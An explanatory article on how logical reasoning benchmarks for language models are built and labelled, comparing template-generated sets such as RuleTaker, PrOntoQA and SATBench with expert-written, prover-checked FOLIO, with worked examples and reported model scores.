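# Expert-written and synthetically generated benchmarks for logical reasoning in language models

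## What a logical reasoning benchmark contains and how its answers are fixed

A logical reasoning benchmark is a set of problems for testing whether a language model can work out what follows from given statements. Each problem gives the model a few premises to accept as true and a conclusion to judge from them. Each conclusion has one correct answer, called its label, and a model's score is the share of its answers that match the labels. Researchers build these problems in two main ways. Some write a program that generates logical formulas, computes the answers and turns the formulas into English. Others ask people who know logic to write the problems in English, translate them into formulas and check the answers with a theorem prover. The choice affects how varied the language is, how often the labels are right, how easily a model can predict them from surface cues, and how much each problem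 costs.

The format is much older than language models. In January 1996 FraCaS, a European project on computational semantics, published a suite of inference problems that its members had written by hand. Cooper, Crouch and colleagues (1996), in *Using the Framework*, held that the best way to test whether a program understands meaning is to give it some text and a claim and ask whether the claim follows. In one problem, the premise is that no delegate finished the report on time, and the claim is that no delegate finished the report. The suite's answer is "Don't know", since somebody may have finished late. MacCartney, in *The FraCaS Textual Inference Problem Set*, a later machine-readable edition, counted 346 problems with an average of 1.55 premises each. They cover quantifiers, plurals, ellipsis, tense and other topics from formal semantics.

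*Towards AI-Complete Question Answering* (Weston, Bordes and colleagues, 2015) introduced bAbI, a set of twenty tasks generated by a simulation instead of written by people. In its small artificial world, characters walk between rooms and pick things up. The program prints sentences about these actions and takes the answers to its questions from the state of the world, so nobody has to judge what the right answer is. The language is simple as a result, with short sentences and a vocabulary of about 150 words. Only one of the tasks is labelled deduction (sheep are afraid of wolves, Gertrude is a sheep, what is Gertrude afraid of?). Most of the others leave the rules implicit, and a model has to learn from examples that someone who went to the office is now at the office. Later generated sets, such as RuleTaker from *Transformers as Soft Reasoners over Language* (Clark, Tafjord and Richardson,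 2020), state the rules in the problem itself. *FOLIO* (Han, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2022) introduced a benchmark that was again written by people, with every sentence paired with a formula.

### A small problem, worked by hand

The right-hand column of the ferry problem below uses first-order logic, a formal language with predicates such as Ramp(x), which means "x has a ramp"; connectives such as "and" and "not"; and the quantifiers "all" and "some". Here x stands for a ferry, ∀x means "for every x", → means "if … then", and ¬ means "not".

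| | English | First-order logic |
|---|---|---|
| Premise 1 | Every ferry that carries cars has a ramp. | ∀x (Cars(x) → Ramp(x)) |
| Premise 2 | No ferry with a ramp docks at the old pier. | ∀x (Ramp(x) → ¬OldPier(x)) |
| Premise 3 | The Heron carries cars. | Cars(heron) |
| Premise 4 | The Tern has a ramp. | Ramp(tern) |
| Conclusion A | The Heron has a ramp. | Ramp(heron) |
| Conclusion B | The Heron docks at the old pier. | OldPier(heron) |
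| Conclusion C | The Tern carries cars. | Cars(tern) |

Premises entail a conclusion when the conclusion must be true in every situation that makes all the premises true. Conclusion A passes. The Heron carries cars, every ferry that carries cars has a ramp, so the Heron has one, and the label is True. For B, take one more step: the Heron has a ramp, no ferry with a ramp docks at the old pier, so the Heron does not dock there. The premises entail the negation of B, which makes its label False. With C the premises run out. Premise 1 goes from cars to ramps and gives no way back, so the Tern might carry cars or might be a passenger boat that happens to have a ramp. The label is Unknown. (Some benchmarks print "Uncertain" for the same thing.)

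Only the premises count as evidence. It makes no difference whether a ferry called the Heron exists, or whether most boats with ramps carry cars. This rule, which FraCaS also had, separates these benchmarks from the wider task of natural language inference, where, as Clark and colleagues note, the accepted answer is whatever a person would typically infer, including from unstated background knowledge.

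### What happens to statements that nobody can prove

Conclusion C gets a different label under a different convention. Reiter (1977), in *On Closed World Data Bases*, distinguished two ways for a program to answer questions from stored facts. Under the open-world assumption, the program accepts only what it can prove. If it instead makes the closed-world assumption, it accepts the negation of a simple positive statement whenever it fails to find a proof of that statement. People read timetables this way when they see no 9:15 sailing listed and conclude that there isn't one.

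In a closed world, "The Tern carries cars" is False because nothing in the premises proves it, and "The Tern does not carry cars" is True. In an open world, both are Unknown. Conclusions A and B have the same labels in either world, but premise 2 is unnecessary in the closed world because B would count as false without it. Tafjord, Dalvi Mishra and Clark (2020) released generated problems under both conventions in *ProofWriter*. Their closed-world version has two labels and excludes negated facts as redundant, while the open-world version allows them and adds Unknown as a third label.

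The closed world is simple to compute but does not work for every kind of premise. Suppose a fifth premise reads "The Gull or the Plover carries cars." Neither boat can be proved to carry cars, so under the convention neither does, which contradicts the premise. RuleTaker avoids this by admitting only rules in which one or more conditions lead to a single conclusion. A benchmark whose writers can use "or" wherever they want needs the open world and its third label. A model can also lose marks even if its logic is sound, when the instructions leave the convention unclear.

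### What a solver does

A solver is a program, such as Z3 or Prover9, that computes what a set of formulas entails. One standard method is to look for contradictions. To test conclusion A, give the solver the four premises together with the negation of A, ¬Ramp(heron). Premise 1, applied to the Heron, turns Cars(heron) into Ramp(heron), which clashes with the added formula. No situation makes the premises true and A false, which is just what entailment means. To find an open-world label, the solver runs two such tests, one with the negation of the conclusion added and one with the conclusion itself:

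- If only the negated conclusion produces a contradiction, the label is True.
- If only the conclusion itself does, the label is False.
- If neither does, the label is Unknown. For conclusion C the solver can exhibit two consistent situations, one in which the Tern carries cars and one in which it does not.

Should both tests end in contradiction, the premises are already inconsistent by themselves. Inconsistent premises entail everything, and the problem has no sensible label.

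The label Unknown is hard to confirm in theory because first-order logic is undecidable. A solver can eventually confirm any entailment that holds, but no method is guaranteed to stop and report that one does not. Cooper and colleagues raised the problem in 1996, asking how a system could tell "no proof exists" from "no proof found yet". It seldom causes trouble on problems as small as those in benchmarks. Brunello, Curaba and colleagues (2026) checked part of FOLIO with Z3 in *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS*, allowing thirty seconds per query, and no FOLIO query ran out of time.

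### The two links behind every label

The solver works on the right-hand column of the table, and the model under test usually gets the middle one. The formulas must therefore yield the label, and they must also mean what the sentences mean. The second condition is called faithfulness, and a solver cannot check it because it treats a predicate such as Cars(x) as an arbitrary symbol. The survey *Natural Language to First-Order Logic LLM-based Autoformalization* (Brunello, Curaba and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this by renaming the predicates P₁ and P₂, which leaves the formula logically identical but removes every hint of its intended meaning. *Do LLMs Game Formalization?* (Kim, Poiroux and Bosselut, 2026) treats the validity of a proof and the faithfulness of its formulas as independent properties, so a valid proof can use mistranslated formulas.

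Suppose whoever formalised premise 1 had turned it round:

∀x (Ramp(x) → Cars(x))

This formula means that every ferry with a ramp carries cars. The Tern has a ramp, so Cars(tern) follows, and the solver correctly returns True for conclusion C given these formulas. But C doesn't follow from the English, so a model that correctly answers Unknown will be marked wrong. The same error makes the other two labels wrong. The fact that the Heron carries cars no longer implies that it has a ramp, so A and B both become Unknown.

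Brunello and colleagues found an error of this kind in MALLS, a published collection of sentences and formulas that the language model GPT-4 generated. In the English sentence, a vacation is relaxing if it includes beautiful scenery and enjoyable activities, but in the formula it is relaxing only if it includes both. Kim and colleagues list reversed implications among common mistranslations, along with "some" for "all", "and" for "if … then", and omitted conditions.

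A missing condition can be harder to catch than a reversed one. If premise 2 is formalised as ∀x ¬OldPier(x), "no ferry docks at the old pier", the restriction to ferries with ramps is lost. The formula is wrong, but A is still True, B is still False and C is still Unknown, so comparing the solver's labels with the expected ones won't reveal the error. Brunello and colleagues warn in their survey that the entailments can agree even when the formulas are incorrect. Agreement is decent evidence for the labels of the conclusions tested, but weaker evidence for the translation, and a conclusion added to the story later may expose the error.

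Some sentences have no single correct formula. Brunello and colleagues flag as ambiguous a sentence that calls an organisation non-profit if it has a charitable mission, pays no profits to its owners and relies mainly on donations. Read strictly, the sentence gives a sufficient condition for being non-profit, but read as a definition, it gives a necessary one too. If another premise says that a particular organisation is non-profit, the claim that it has a charitable mission is labelled Unknown under the strict reading and True under the definition. "Either … or" is similarly ambiguous, since it may or may not exclude both. The solver can process either formula, so a person has to choose between them or rewrite the sentence.

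### Two orders of construction

Logic-first construction, or reverse construction, begins with the formulas. A program generates them, computes what they entail and then translates them into English. The labels follow exactly from the formulas and cost almost nothing to produce, and the author can set the reasoning depth (the number of inference steps between premises and conclusion) in advance. However, the English may still misstate the formulas. If the program uses templates, which are fixed sentence patterns with slots such as "If someone is X then they are Y", a person can check each pattern once and rely on it in every later sentence, but the language is stiff. If a language model then rewrites the sentences to sound natural, any one of them may no longer match its formula, and the label may then be wrong.

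In text-first construction, or forward construction, an author writes the problem in prose and someone then formalises it. The language can be as varied as the author likes. The author also usually has an answer in mind, which doesn't depend on the formulas and so can be used to check the solver's result. The solver derives the label from the formulas as reliably as before, but each freely written sentence needs its own translation, which may reverse an "if" or drop a condition. A second translator can catch only some of these errors. In *HyperLogic* (2026), a Chinese benchmark from Fudan University and Tencent, two AI agents from different model families formalise each problem independently, and a human expert reviews even the answers on which they agree, because both may have misread the text in the same way.

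Logic-first and text-first problems are both vulnerable to a mismatch between the text and the formula. In a logic-first problem, a mismatch means that the English has failed to express the formula, and the remedy is to reword the English. In a text-first problem, it means that the formula has failed to capture the English, and the remedy is to correct the formula and run the solver again. In either case, the label is valid only if it is the answer that follows from the text the model reads.

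*HyperLogic* also objects that the logic-first order tests little of one part of reasoning, finding a faithful formalisation. Text generated from a formula comes with a ready-made formalisation, so the solver hardly has to find one. The objection is fair if the benchmark is meant to measure reasoning about ordinary language, but a ready-made formalisation is an advantage for measuring deduction separately from reading comprehension.

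### A right label and a reasoned answer

Even when every label is valid, a model can answer correctly without reasoning from the premises. It may guess, or it may use a shortcut, a feature of the problem that predicts the label. If most conclusions containing "not" were False in some benchmark, for example, a model could score well by looking for that word. To guard against a crude version of this, Cooper and colleagues insisted on including inferences that fail, since a suite of only valid ones would invite "conscious and unconscious cheating". Even so, by MacCartney's count, 52% of the answers in their suite are a plain "Yes", 27% "Don't know" and 9% "No", so a program that always answered yes would get about half of the problems right.

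Clark and colleagues trained models that reached 99% accuracy on generated problems. They concluded that the models could reproduce the input-output behavior of a formal reasoner, but left open whether this amounted to reasoning. Later work has looked at the intermediate steps. *Beyond Correctness* (2025) used theorem proving to check the arguments that models write out before answering, and found that models with similar answer accuracy differed clearly in how coherent their logic was.

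## The case for generating problems from logic with templates

The main argument for generating problems from logic is that the program computes the answer before it writes any English, so nobody has to judge what follows from the text. Benchmark builders can also control difficulty, for example by adding inference steps without changing the vocabulary. They can generate new problems when an old set has leaked into training data, and they can use made-up content so that a model can't answer from world knowledge.

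Lin, Le Bras and colleagues (2025), in *ZebraLogic*, a benchmark of logic puzzles, ask for much the same things from any test of reasoning: separation from domain knowledge, precise control of complexity, little leakage and objective scoring. Helff, Omar and colleagues (2025), in *SLR*, describe a generator that needs no human annotation, and they call the overlap between its output and existing data statistically negligible. (Its tasks are inductive: the model has to find a rule that fits some examples.)

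A generator can keep producing fresh problems, but a published set doesn't stay fresh once anyone can download it. Zheng, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *QMFOL*, warn that the early generated sets may now overlap with training data. Generating a new set requires the code, and Saparov and He (2022), in *Language Models Are Greedy Reasoners*, listed ProofWriter's generation code as unavailable.

### How RuleTaker builds a problem

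RuleTaker, from 2020, is a simple example of the method. The program first makes up a theory, a small set of facts and rules. It picks only a few names and attributes, from pools of about ten and fourteen, so that the same ones keep recurring. It then draws 1 to 16 facts and 1 to 9 rules at random. Half of the problems are about people with attributes such as being big or kind, and the other half are about animals that also chase, eat or like one another. Both kinds come with and without negation.

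A rule has one or more conditions, a single conclusion and at most one variable. The subject of the conclusion must appear in the conditions. Clark and colleagues give an example in which Alan is blue, rough and young; Bob is big and round; Charlie is big, blue and green; and Dave is green and rough. The example's four rules are below, with ∧ for "and".

| | Formula | English |
|---|---|---|
| Rule 1 | is(x, Big) → is(x, Rough) | Big people are rough. |
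| Rule 2 | is(x, Young) ∧ is(x, Round) → is(x, Kind) | If someone is young and round then they are kind. |
| Rule 3 | is(x, Round) ∧ is(x, Big) → is(x, Blue) | If someone is round and big then they are blue. |
| Rule 4 | is(x, Rough) → is(x, Green) | All rough people are green. |

The program then applies every rule to every fact until nothing new appears. On the first pass, Bob becomes rough by rule 1 and blue by rule 3, Charlie becomes rough by rule 1, and Alan, already rough, becomes green by rule 4. On the second pass, Bob, now rough, becomes green. A third pass adds nothing. Rule 2 never applies because no one is both young and round. The reasoning depth of a fact is the depth of its shallowest proof, so "Bob is green" has depth 2 and "Bob is big", which the theory states, has depth 0.

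The program discards any theory that contradicts itself or whose deepest conclusion falls short of the target depth, then tries again.

Then it chooses the questions. For each depth it takes one proven fact as a true statement and negates another proven fact to get a false one:

| Depth | Label True | Label False |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Bob is big. | Dave is not rough. |
| 1 | Alan is green. | Charlie is not rough. |
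| 2 | Bob is green. | Bob is not green. |

The program adds the same number of questions about facts that have no proof. RuleTaker assumes a closed world, so "Bob is kind", "Dave is blue" and "Charlie is round" are all false. The program negates the other half of these unproven facts, so "Alan is not kind", "Dave is not big" and "Charlie is not young" are all true. This makes twelve questions in total, six true and six false. A theory of depth d yields up to 4(d + 1) questions, and a model that always gives the same answer gets half of them right.

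The program generates the English last. It has three sentence patterns for rules, all of which appear in the table of rules: the "if … then" form, the "all" form and the bare plural. It also uses a few extra rules to insert pronouns, which make the sentences more fluent. Clark and colleagues generated five datasets of 100,000 questions each, with maximum depths of 0, 1, 2, 3 and 5, and used different theories for training and testing.

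### Labels that are correct by construction

Each label in RuleTaker is based on either a proof or a completed search that found none. The search always ends because a theory has only a few characters and attributes, which limits it to a finite number of possible conclusions. If the program has derived every conclusion that follows from the theory and "Bob is kind" is not among them, then that statement has no proof. Translating the logic into English is unlikely to make the label wrong, because each sentence pattern always stands for the same logical form.

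All of this depends on the program being correct, and Tafjord and colleagues found three faults in the original RuleTaker when they reused its data for ProofWriter. The most serious was a bug in the check for rules that depend on each other through negation, which let through a few theories that should have been excluded. An example of such rules is the pair "if Bob is not red then he is blue" and "if Bob is not blue then he is red". In a closed world, Bob can consistently be blue because nothing proves him red, or red because nothing proves him blue, so a question about his colour has no single correct label.

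Tafjord and colleagues corrected the faults and regenerated the theories. This is an advantage over a hand-written benchmark, where someone has to find and repair the bad problems one at a time. But a bug in a generator can put the same mistake into every set it produces until somebody notices.

### What controlled depth makes it possible to measure

The 99% accuracy on RuleTaker belonged to RoBERTa, a language model from 2019, after training on problems of the same depths as the test. The more interesting test used depths that the model had not seen in training. Clark and colleagues trained one model on each dataset and tested all of them on questions up to depth 5, with these accuracies in per cent:

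| Training depth | Test depth 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 57.9 | 34.3 | 20.4 | 10.2 | 11.2 |
| Up to 1 | 100 | 99.0 | 36.8 | 23.1 | 11.4 | 12.3 |
| Up to 2 | 100 | 98.8 | 98.8 | 71.1 | 43.4 | 37.2 |
| Up to 3 | 100 | 98.5 | 98.8 | 98.5 | 98.8 | 97.6 |
| Up to 5 | 100 | 98.4 | 98.4 | 98.8 | 99.2 | 99.8 |

The model trained only on depth 0 did far worse than guessing on the deeper questions. It had learned to call a statement false unless the theory stated it outright, and most of the deeper questions were about statements that could be proved from the theory. Training on depths up to 3 was enough for a model to generalize to depths 4 and 5. A benchmark has to record the depth of each question to show where this change happens.

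Clark and colleagues also used the stored proofs to choose sentences to delete from problems where the model had correctly called a statement true. When they deleted a sentence that every proof needed, the answer should have changed to false, and it did in 81% of cases. When they deleted an irrelevant sentence, the model kept its answer more than 99% of the time. The model's behaviour was therefore close to that of a theorem prover, which would have got every case right.

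*Logical Phase Transitions* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) later controlled difficulty more finely and found a less regular pattern. It scores each problem by its logical operators and number of inference steps. On the paper's own synthetic data, accuracy stayed fairly level over some ranges of this score and then fell abruptly, a pattern that an average over problems of mixed difficulty would have hidden. The drops appeared in several families of open models and in smaller versions of GPT-4.1.

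### Proofs and invented words

ProofWriter kept RuleTaker's way of generating theories and attached every possible proof to each answer that has one. Some of its depth-5 questions have more than 3,000 proofs. In its open-world version, "Bob is kind" from the example above would be Unknown. RuleTaker assigned a depth even to questions without a proof, based on how far the failed search went, whereas ProofWriter assigns no depth to those questions.

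When a dataset includes proofs, researchers can check a model's argument as well as its answer. Tafjord and colleagues trained a model to generate whole proofs at once on problems up to depth 3, then tested it at depth 5. In the open-world version, it got 93.7% of the answers right but only 35.1% of the proofs. That gap is large, even allowing for strict marking that accepted a proof only if it exactly matched one of the stored proofs.

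PrOntoQA, the benchmark that Saparov and He introduced, makes it possible to check each step of a model's written reasoning. Its generator works in four stages:

1. It makes a chain of 3 to 10 concepts, each a subtype of the next, and gives some of them properties.
2. It picks a starting concept, places a character there and walks up the chain for the required number of steps. This walk is the proof.
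3. It turns the whole chain into English with a small grammar, which gives the premises.
4. It turns the proof into a question, a worked answer and a label.

The concepts can have invented names. A short problem might read: "Each yumpus is a dumpus. Dumpuses are rompuses. Every rompus is shy. Max is a yumpus. True or false: Max is shy." Reaching the answer, True, takes three steps. The generator also adds a sentence about an unrelated creature that is not shy, because otherwise a model could answer just from how the word "shy" appears.

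The grammar is simple enough that a program can parse each sentence of a model's answer into a formula and test whether it follows from the earlier ones. The program can distinguish between invalid steps, steps that skip ahead, and valid steps that lead away from the question. Saparov and He used this method to study InstructGPT, an OpenAI model from 2022. On five-step problems with invented words, 93.2% of its steps were strictly valid. In failed proofs, the first mistake was most often a valid step in the wrong direction, so the model's main difficulty was planning a proof.

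The same experiments support the argument for invented content. The generator can also produce problems about real concepts, using statements that are true, such as "all cats are carnivores", or false, such as "all mammals are cats". InstructGPT did much better on the problems with true statements, and its accuracy on them did not fall when the number of steps rose from three to five. On five-step problems with invented words and the premises in reverse order, its accuracy fell to chance. Saparov and He concluded that the model used its knowledge of the world to skip steps. A benchmark with only true statements would therefore have overestimated how well the model could deduce.

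LogicNLI (2021) moved beyond RuleTaker's if-then rules towards broader first-order logic. The survey *Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) describes it as 30,000 entries generated from logical rules, without commonsense reasoning. In its comparison of benchmarks, *SATBench* (Wei, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes LogicNLI as giving less control over difficulty than RuleTaker.

### Puzzles with a measurable search space

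A long chain of deductions can still be easy if each step has only one option. Puzzles require trying possibilities and abandoning those that fail. *SAT-RL* (2026), a paper on training language models with solvers, includes ZebraLogic and SATBench among the generated puzzles whose solutions a program can check exactly.

ZebraLogic uses the familiar puzzle about a row of houses. Each occupant has a name, a drink, a hobby and so on, and no two occupants share a value. A program fills in the solution at random and lists every true clue of the allowed types. It then tries removing clues at random, while a solver checks that the remaining clues still have only one solution. It stops when it can't remove any more. Each type of clue has its own template, such as one for "directly to the left of".

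Lin and colleagues give an example with three houses. The cook lives directly to the left of the milk drinker, so the milk drinker can't be in the first house. Another clue rules out the second, so the milk drinker is in the third and the cook is in the second. Eric is the milk drinker and Arnold is not in the first house, so Arnold is the cook and Peter lives in the first house. The remaining clues settle the drinks and hobbies in the same way.

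Before any clues are applied, a grid with N houses and M attributes can be filled in (N!)^M ways, because each attribute has N! possible orders. Three houses with four attributes give 6⁴ = 1,296 possibilities, and four houses with three attributes give 24³ = 13,824. The largest puzzles, with six houses and six attributes, have more than 10¹⁷. But a big grid with informative clues may be easy, so Lin and colleagues also count how often the solver Z3 reaches a contradiction and backtracks, averaged over 32 runs. A puzzle with no contradictions usually needs only straightforward deduction.

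The benchmark has 1,000 puzzles, 40 for each of 25 grid sizes. In early 2025, OpenAI's o1 solved 97.2% of the puzzles in the group with the smallest search spaces and 42.5% in the group with the largest. These scores are now out of date, but the generator can make larger grids for stronger models.

SATBench tests whether a model can tell if a set of conditions can all hold at once, which is the same test a solver runs to check entailment. A program samples a formula made of clauses, each a set of alternatives joined by "or", and a solver checks whether any assignment of true and false satisfies them all. The number of clauses, from 4 to 50, sets the difficulty.

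When the story is about musicians, one of the formulas that Wei and colleagues use gives roughly these conditions: Carol performs rock; either Bob does not perform jazz or Alice does; Alice does not perform jazz; and either Carol does not perform rock or Bob performs jazz. Because Carol performs rock, Bob must perform jazz, and then Alice must too. That contradicts the third condition, so the answer is that no arrangement works.

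SATBench words its puzzles with a language model, GPT-4o, instead of templates. GPT-4o makes up a story, matches each variable to something in it and rewrites every clause as a condition. The benchmark therefore needs two checks that RuleTaker doesn't. In the first, GPT-4o compares the conditions with the formula. In the second, a language model translates the conditions back into logic, and a solver tests whether the answer is still the same. Wei and colleagues drop any puzzle that fails either check.

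They also inspected 100 examples by hand. The stories and variables were right in all of them, but the translation of clauses was right in only 97%. In one error, the clause meant that if Dr. Brown is assigned project 0, he is also assigned project 1, but the English had "if Dr. Brown is not assigned project 0". The round-trip check can miss such errors because it compares only the final answers, and an error in one clause out of twenty may not change the answer.

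### Restrictions that the builders acknowledge

Clark and colleagues claimed only that their models emulate a formal reasoner in a restricted language, and said there might still be a large gap between this and inference in natural language. The theories have fewer than 20 facts and 10 rules. Each rule is limited to one variable, so the language can't express that a father's father is a grandfather. It also doesn't cover sentences like "Most birds fly", whose formal meaning is unclear.

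Even within this language, a correct label can look wrong to an ordinary reader. Suppose the only premise is that my car doesn't work if it has no petrol. Most people would say they don't know whether the car works. The conclusion that it doesn't work is correct only under the closed-world convention, which treats the car as having no petrol because nothing proves that it has any.

A generator can also leave out kinds of problem by accident. Clark and colleagues tested their models on hand-written rules about electrical circuits. On the most complex set, the model trained on the deepest problems scored 76.7%, while one trained only up to depth 1 scored 97.5%. Almost all the failures on this set by models trained at greater depths came from a type of question that the generator hardly ever produced, so more data from the same generator would have had the same gap.

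The later benchmarks are also narrow. PrOntoQA tests a single rule of deduction, which infers "Fae is a carnivore" from "all cats are carnivores" and "Fae is a cat", and Saparov and He used it for at most five steps. SATBench tests only whether a set of true-or-false conditions can all be satisfied at once. These restrictions are a large part of why the problems are easy to generate and check, but they also limit how much a high score can show about reasoning in general.

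## The case for problems written by experts and checked with a prover

Experts can write problems with qualities that template generators leave out. Han and colleagues, who released FOLIO in 2022 and published the final version in 2024, wanted a benchmark with natural sentences, real topics and a wide range of logical forms. They objected that existing benchmarks were weak in either the complexity of their reasoning or the naturalness of their language, and that the problems in RuleTaker and LogicNLI were not written from knowledge of the real world. To keep the labels reliable, they paired every sentence with a formula and used a prover to check that the formulas give the intended answer.

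Each of FOLIO's 487 stories is a set of premises with one or more conclusions, for a total of 1,430 conclusions. By the authors' count, it uses 4,351 different words, compared with 101 in RuleTaker. Its sentences take 76 distinct logical forms, compared with 48 in RuleTaker, even though RuleTaker has hundreds of thousands of problems.

The annotators were college or graduate students with native or near-native English who had taken a course in first-order logic or studied it on their own. The work took 980 hours and had six stages:

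1. WikiLogic collection: annotators write stories from scratch.
2. HybLogic collection: annotators write stories that follow generated logical patterns.
3. Quality control of the English.
4. Quality control of the formulas.
5. Alignment review, which compares each sentence with its formula.
6. Verification of the formulas and labels with a prover.

### Stories that start from a Wikipedia page

For WikiLogic, annotators clicked Wikipedia's random-article link until a page gave them an idea. They then wrote premises, conclusions, labels and formulas without a template. This produced 304 of the 487 stories. The story below, slightly shortened, came from the page on wild turkeys (∨ means "or").

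| | English | First-order logic |
|---|---|---|
| Premise 1 | Wild turkeys come in six types: Eastern, Osceola, Gould's, Merriam's, Rio Grande and Ocellated. | ∀x (WildTurkey(x) → (Eastern(x) ∨ Osceola(x) ∨ Goulds(x) ∨ Merriams(x) ∨ RioGrande(x) ∨ Ocellated(x))) |
| Premise 2 | Tom is not an Eastern wild turkey. | ¬Eastern(tom) |
| Premise 3 | Tom is not an Osceola wild turkey. | ¬Osceola(tom) |
| Premise 4 | Tom is not a Gould's wild turkey. | ¬Goulds(tom) |
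| Premise 5 | Tom is neither a Merriam's nor a Rio Grande wild turkey. | ¬Merriams(tom) ∧ ¬RioGrande(tom) |
| Premise 6 | Tom is a wild turkey. | WildTurkey(tom) |
| Conclusion A | Tom is an Ocellated wild turkey. | Ocellated(tom) |
| Conclusion B | Tom is an Eastern wild turkey. | Eastern(tom) |
| Conclusion C | Joey is a wild turkey. | WildTurkey(joey) |

Conclusion A is labeled True because Tom is a wild turkey (premise 6), so he belongs to one of the six types (premise 1), and premises 2 to 5 rule out every type except Ocellated. Conclusion B is labeled False because premise 2 alone contradicts it. Conclusion C is labeled Unknown because Joey does not appear in any premise, so all six premises can be true whether or not he is a wild turkey.

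RuleTaker could not have produced this story, because its rules cannot end in a list of alternatives such as the six types in premise 1. The same premise shows how much judgement goes into a formalisation. Its formula assigns every wild turkey to one of the types but omits the reverse, that an Ocellated wild turkey, for example, is a wild turkey. The omission doesn't affect any of the three labels, but if someone added the conclusion "If Joey is an Ocellated wild turkey, then he is a wild turkey," any reader would call it True and the solver would return Unknown.

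### Stories written over chains of syllogisms

Han and colleagues found that writing logically sound stories from scratch took a lot of time, and that inventing complex and varied patterns of inference was the hardest part. For HybLogic, they generated the patterns first. They started from syllogisms, arguments with two premises and one conclusion about categories, such as "All M are P; all S are M; so all S are P." Of the 256 possible forms, 24 are valid. They combined the valid forms into longer chains by using the conclusion of one syllogism as a premise of the next, and added "and", "or" and "if … then". The annotators then replaced the letters with real categories and wrote the story in their own words.

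A program supplied the structure of the 183 HybLogic stories and people supplied the language, so the stories are partly synthetic. This matters when comparing FOLIO with generated benchmarks, because much of FOLIO's difficulty comes from the generated part. Most WikiLogic conclusions need one to five premises, while most HybLogic conclusions need five to eight.

The FOLIO paper prints one of the templates, and *Learning to Reason via Mixture-of-Thought for Logical Reasoning* (2025) quotes a story that fits it almost line by line:

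| Template | Story |
|---|---|
| All M are P. All S are M. | (In effect: everyone who has lunch in the company appears there.) |
| Either S or A. | Employees have lunch either in the company building or at home. |
| All A are B. | If an employee has lunch at home, they are working remotely from home. |
| All D are B. | All employees who are in other countries work remotely from home. |
| No C are B. | No managers work remotely from home. |
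| a is either a C or a P. | James appears in the company today if and only if he is a manager. |

One of the template's conclusions, labeled True, is that if a is either a C or a D, then it is not the case that a is either an A or a B. For James, this means that if he is either a manager or in another country, then it is not the case that he either has lunch at home or works remotely.

The template and the story in the last row of the table don't match. In the template, James either is a manager or appears in the company, but not both, while in the story both are true or neither is. The True label is correct only for the story. If James is in another country, he works remotely, so he is not a manager. In the story, this means he doesn't appear in the company, so he can't have lunch there and must have it at home. He therefore both has lunch at home and works remotely, and the conclusion holds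 because FOLIO uses "either … or" to exclude both. If he is a manager instead, he does neither, and the conclusion also holds.

With the template's version of the last premise, a James who is in another country and is not a manager must appear in the company, and nothing stops him from having lunch there. He would then work remotely without having lunch at home, and the conclusion would be false. (A remote worker who eats in the company canteen is odd, but no premise forbids it.)

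### Making the English accurate and unambiguous

In the third stage, specialists in language processing or computational linguistics reviewed the sentences and screened all the stories for factual errors, bias and stereotypes. They found at least one such problem in 39.2% of the stories. The team rewrote stories that conflicted with established facts and removed strongly opinionated or biased ones. They accepted loose generalisations such as "Tigers eat other animals", but often added a phrase to narrow a sweeping claim. For example, they wrote that "all science fiction that Dan knows" comes from an imaginative process, because someone could dispute the claim about all science fiction.

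The logic does not require the stories to be factually accurate. Accuracy makes them more like real reasoning, but it also lets models skip steps by using facts learned in training, as InstructGPT did when Saparov and He tested it on true statements.

The team also wrote rules against ambiguity. "Either … or" always means one or the other but not both. For the inclusive sense, annotators wrote "A or B", adding "or both" only where the meaning or the facts made it important. Otherwise, they left the model to work out which sense applied, to keep the sentence natural. "Both or neither" was especially awkward to express, and the rules recommend a pattern like "John either works out and stretches, or he does neither". *Towards Generalist Prompting for Large Language Models by Mental Models* (2024) quotes a version of the premise about James that has this form, in which he either is a manager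 and appears in the company, or neither is a manager nor appears there.

Han and colleagues acknowledge that these rules limit some variation in the language, so FOLIO's English is natural but regulated. Someone who doesn't know the convention for "either … or" might still choose the wrong label for a conclusion like the one about James.

### Checking the formulas

Annotators at first translated similar sentences into formulas in different ways, some of which were not logically equivalent. The fourth stage therefore gave specialists in first-order logic a common set of rules. A formula should keep as much of the sentence's meaning as possible and stay close to its structure. It should break a word into parts only where the meaning requires it, so "John is a bachelor" becomes Bachelor(john) rather than separate predicates for being unmarried and being a man. The formulas omit tense, and the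 logic cannot express possibility or necessity. These simplifications keep the formulas manageable, but the translation would fail for a story that depended on the difference between "was" and "is".

In the fifth stage, reviewers checked that each sentence and its formula meant the same, and they added commonsense premises that the writers had left out. Suppose one premise puts a museum in Leeds and another puts Leeds in England. A reader concludes at once that the museum is in England, but a solver can't, because LocatedIn is just a symbol to it. The missing premise is that location is transitive:

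∀x ∀y ∀z ((LocatedIn(x, y) ∧ LocatedIn(y, z)) → LocatedIn(x, z))

Reviewers added such premises in English as well as in logic, so the model's input includes everything the solver uses. They had to do the same for family relations, because without an added premise a solver can't infer that Ben is family to Ann from the fact that Ann is family to Ben.

The last stage used a small inference engine from a Stanford course on artificial intelligence. The team wrote a converter that turns each formula into Python code, and the engine returns True, False or Unknown for every conclusion. They decided against using GPT-4 for the conversion because they could not be sure its output would always be right. The check finds syntax errors in the formulas and labels that don't match them.

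The main advantage over unchecked human writing is that each problem has two labels, one from the writer's reading of the story and one the engine derives from the formulas. A disagreement between them shows that something needs attention. But the engine can't check whether a formula is faithful to its sentence, and Brunello and colleagues later judged 42.5% of the formalisations in FOLIO's validation set to be wrong. Schoelkopf and colleagues themselves have since released a new version of FOLIO with corrections.

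### How people and models did on FOLIO

To see whether people could solve the problems, Han and colleagues gave the test set to two groups of native English speakers. Computer science students who knew first-order logic agreed with the labels 95.98% of the time, while community college and high school students agreed 61.82% of the time.

The experts' score is good evidence for the benchmark, since it shows that trained readers can usually work out the intended label from the text. The other group's score is harder to interpret. Han and colleagues plausibly take it to show that the problems require knowledge of logic, but some of the gap between the groups may come from conventions that only trained readers know, such as ignoring everything outside the premises.

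GPT-4, then one of the strongest models available, got 64.2% right with eight solved examples in its prompt. Answering True every time would have scored 38.5%. When GPT-4 received the formulas instead of the English, it scored almost the same, 64.0%, so the wording was probably not its main difficulty. The team's review of its wrong answers supports this, since in about 65% of them GPT-4 had failed to build a correct chain of reasoning for a complex problem.

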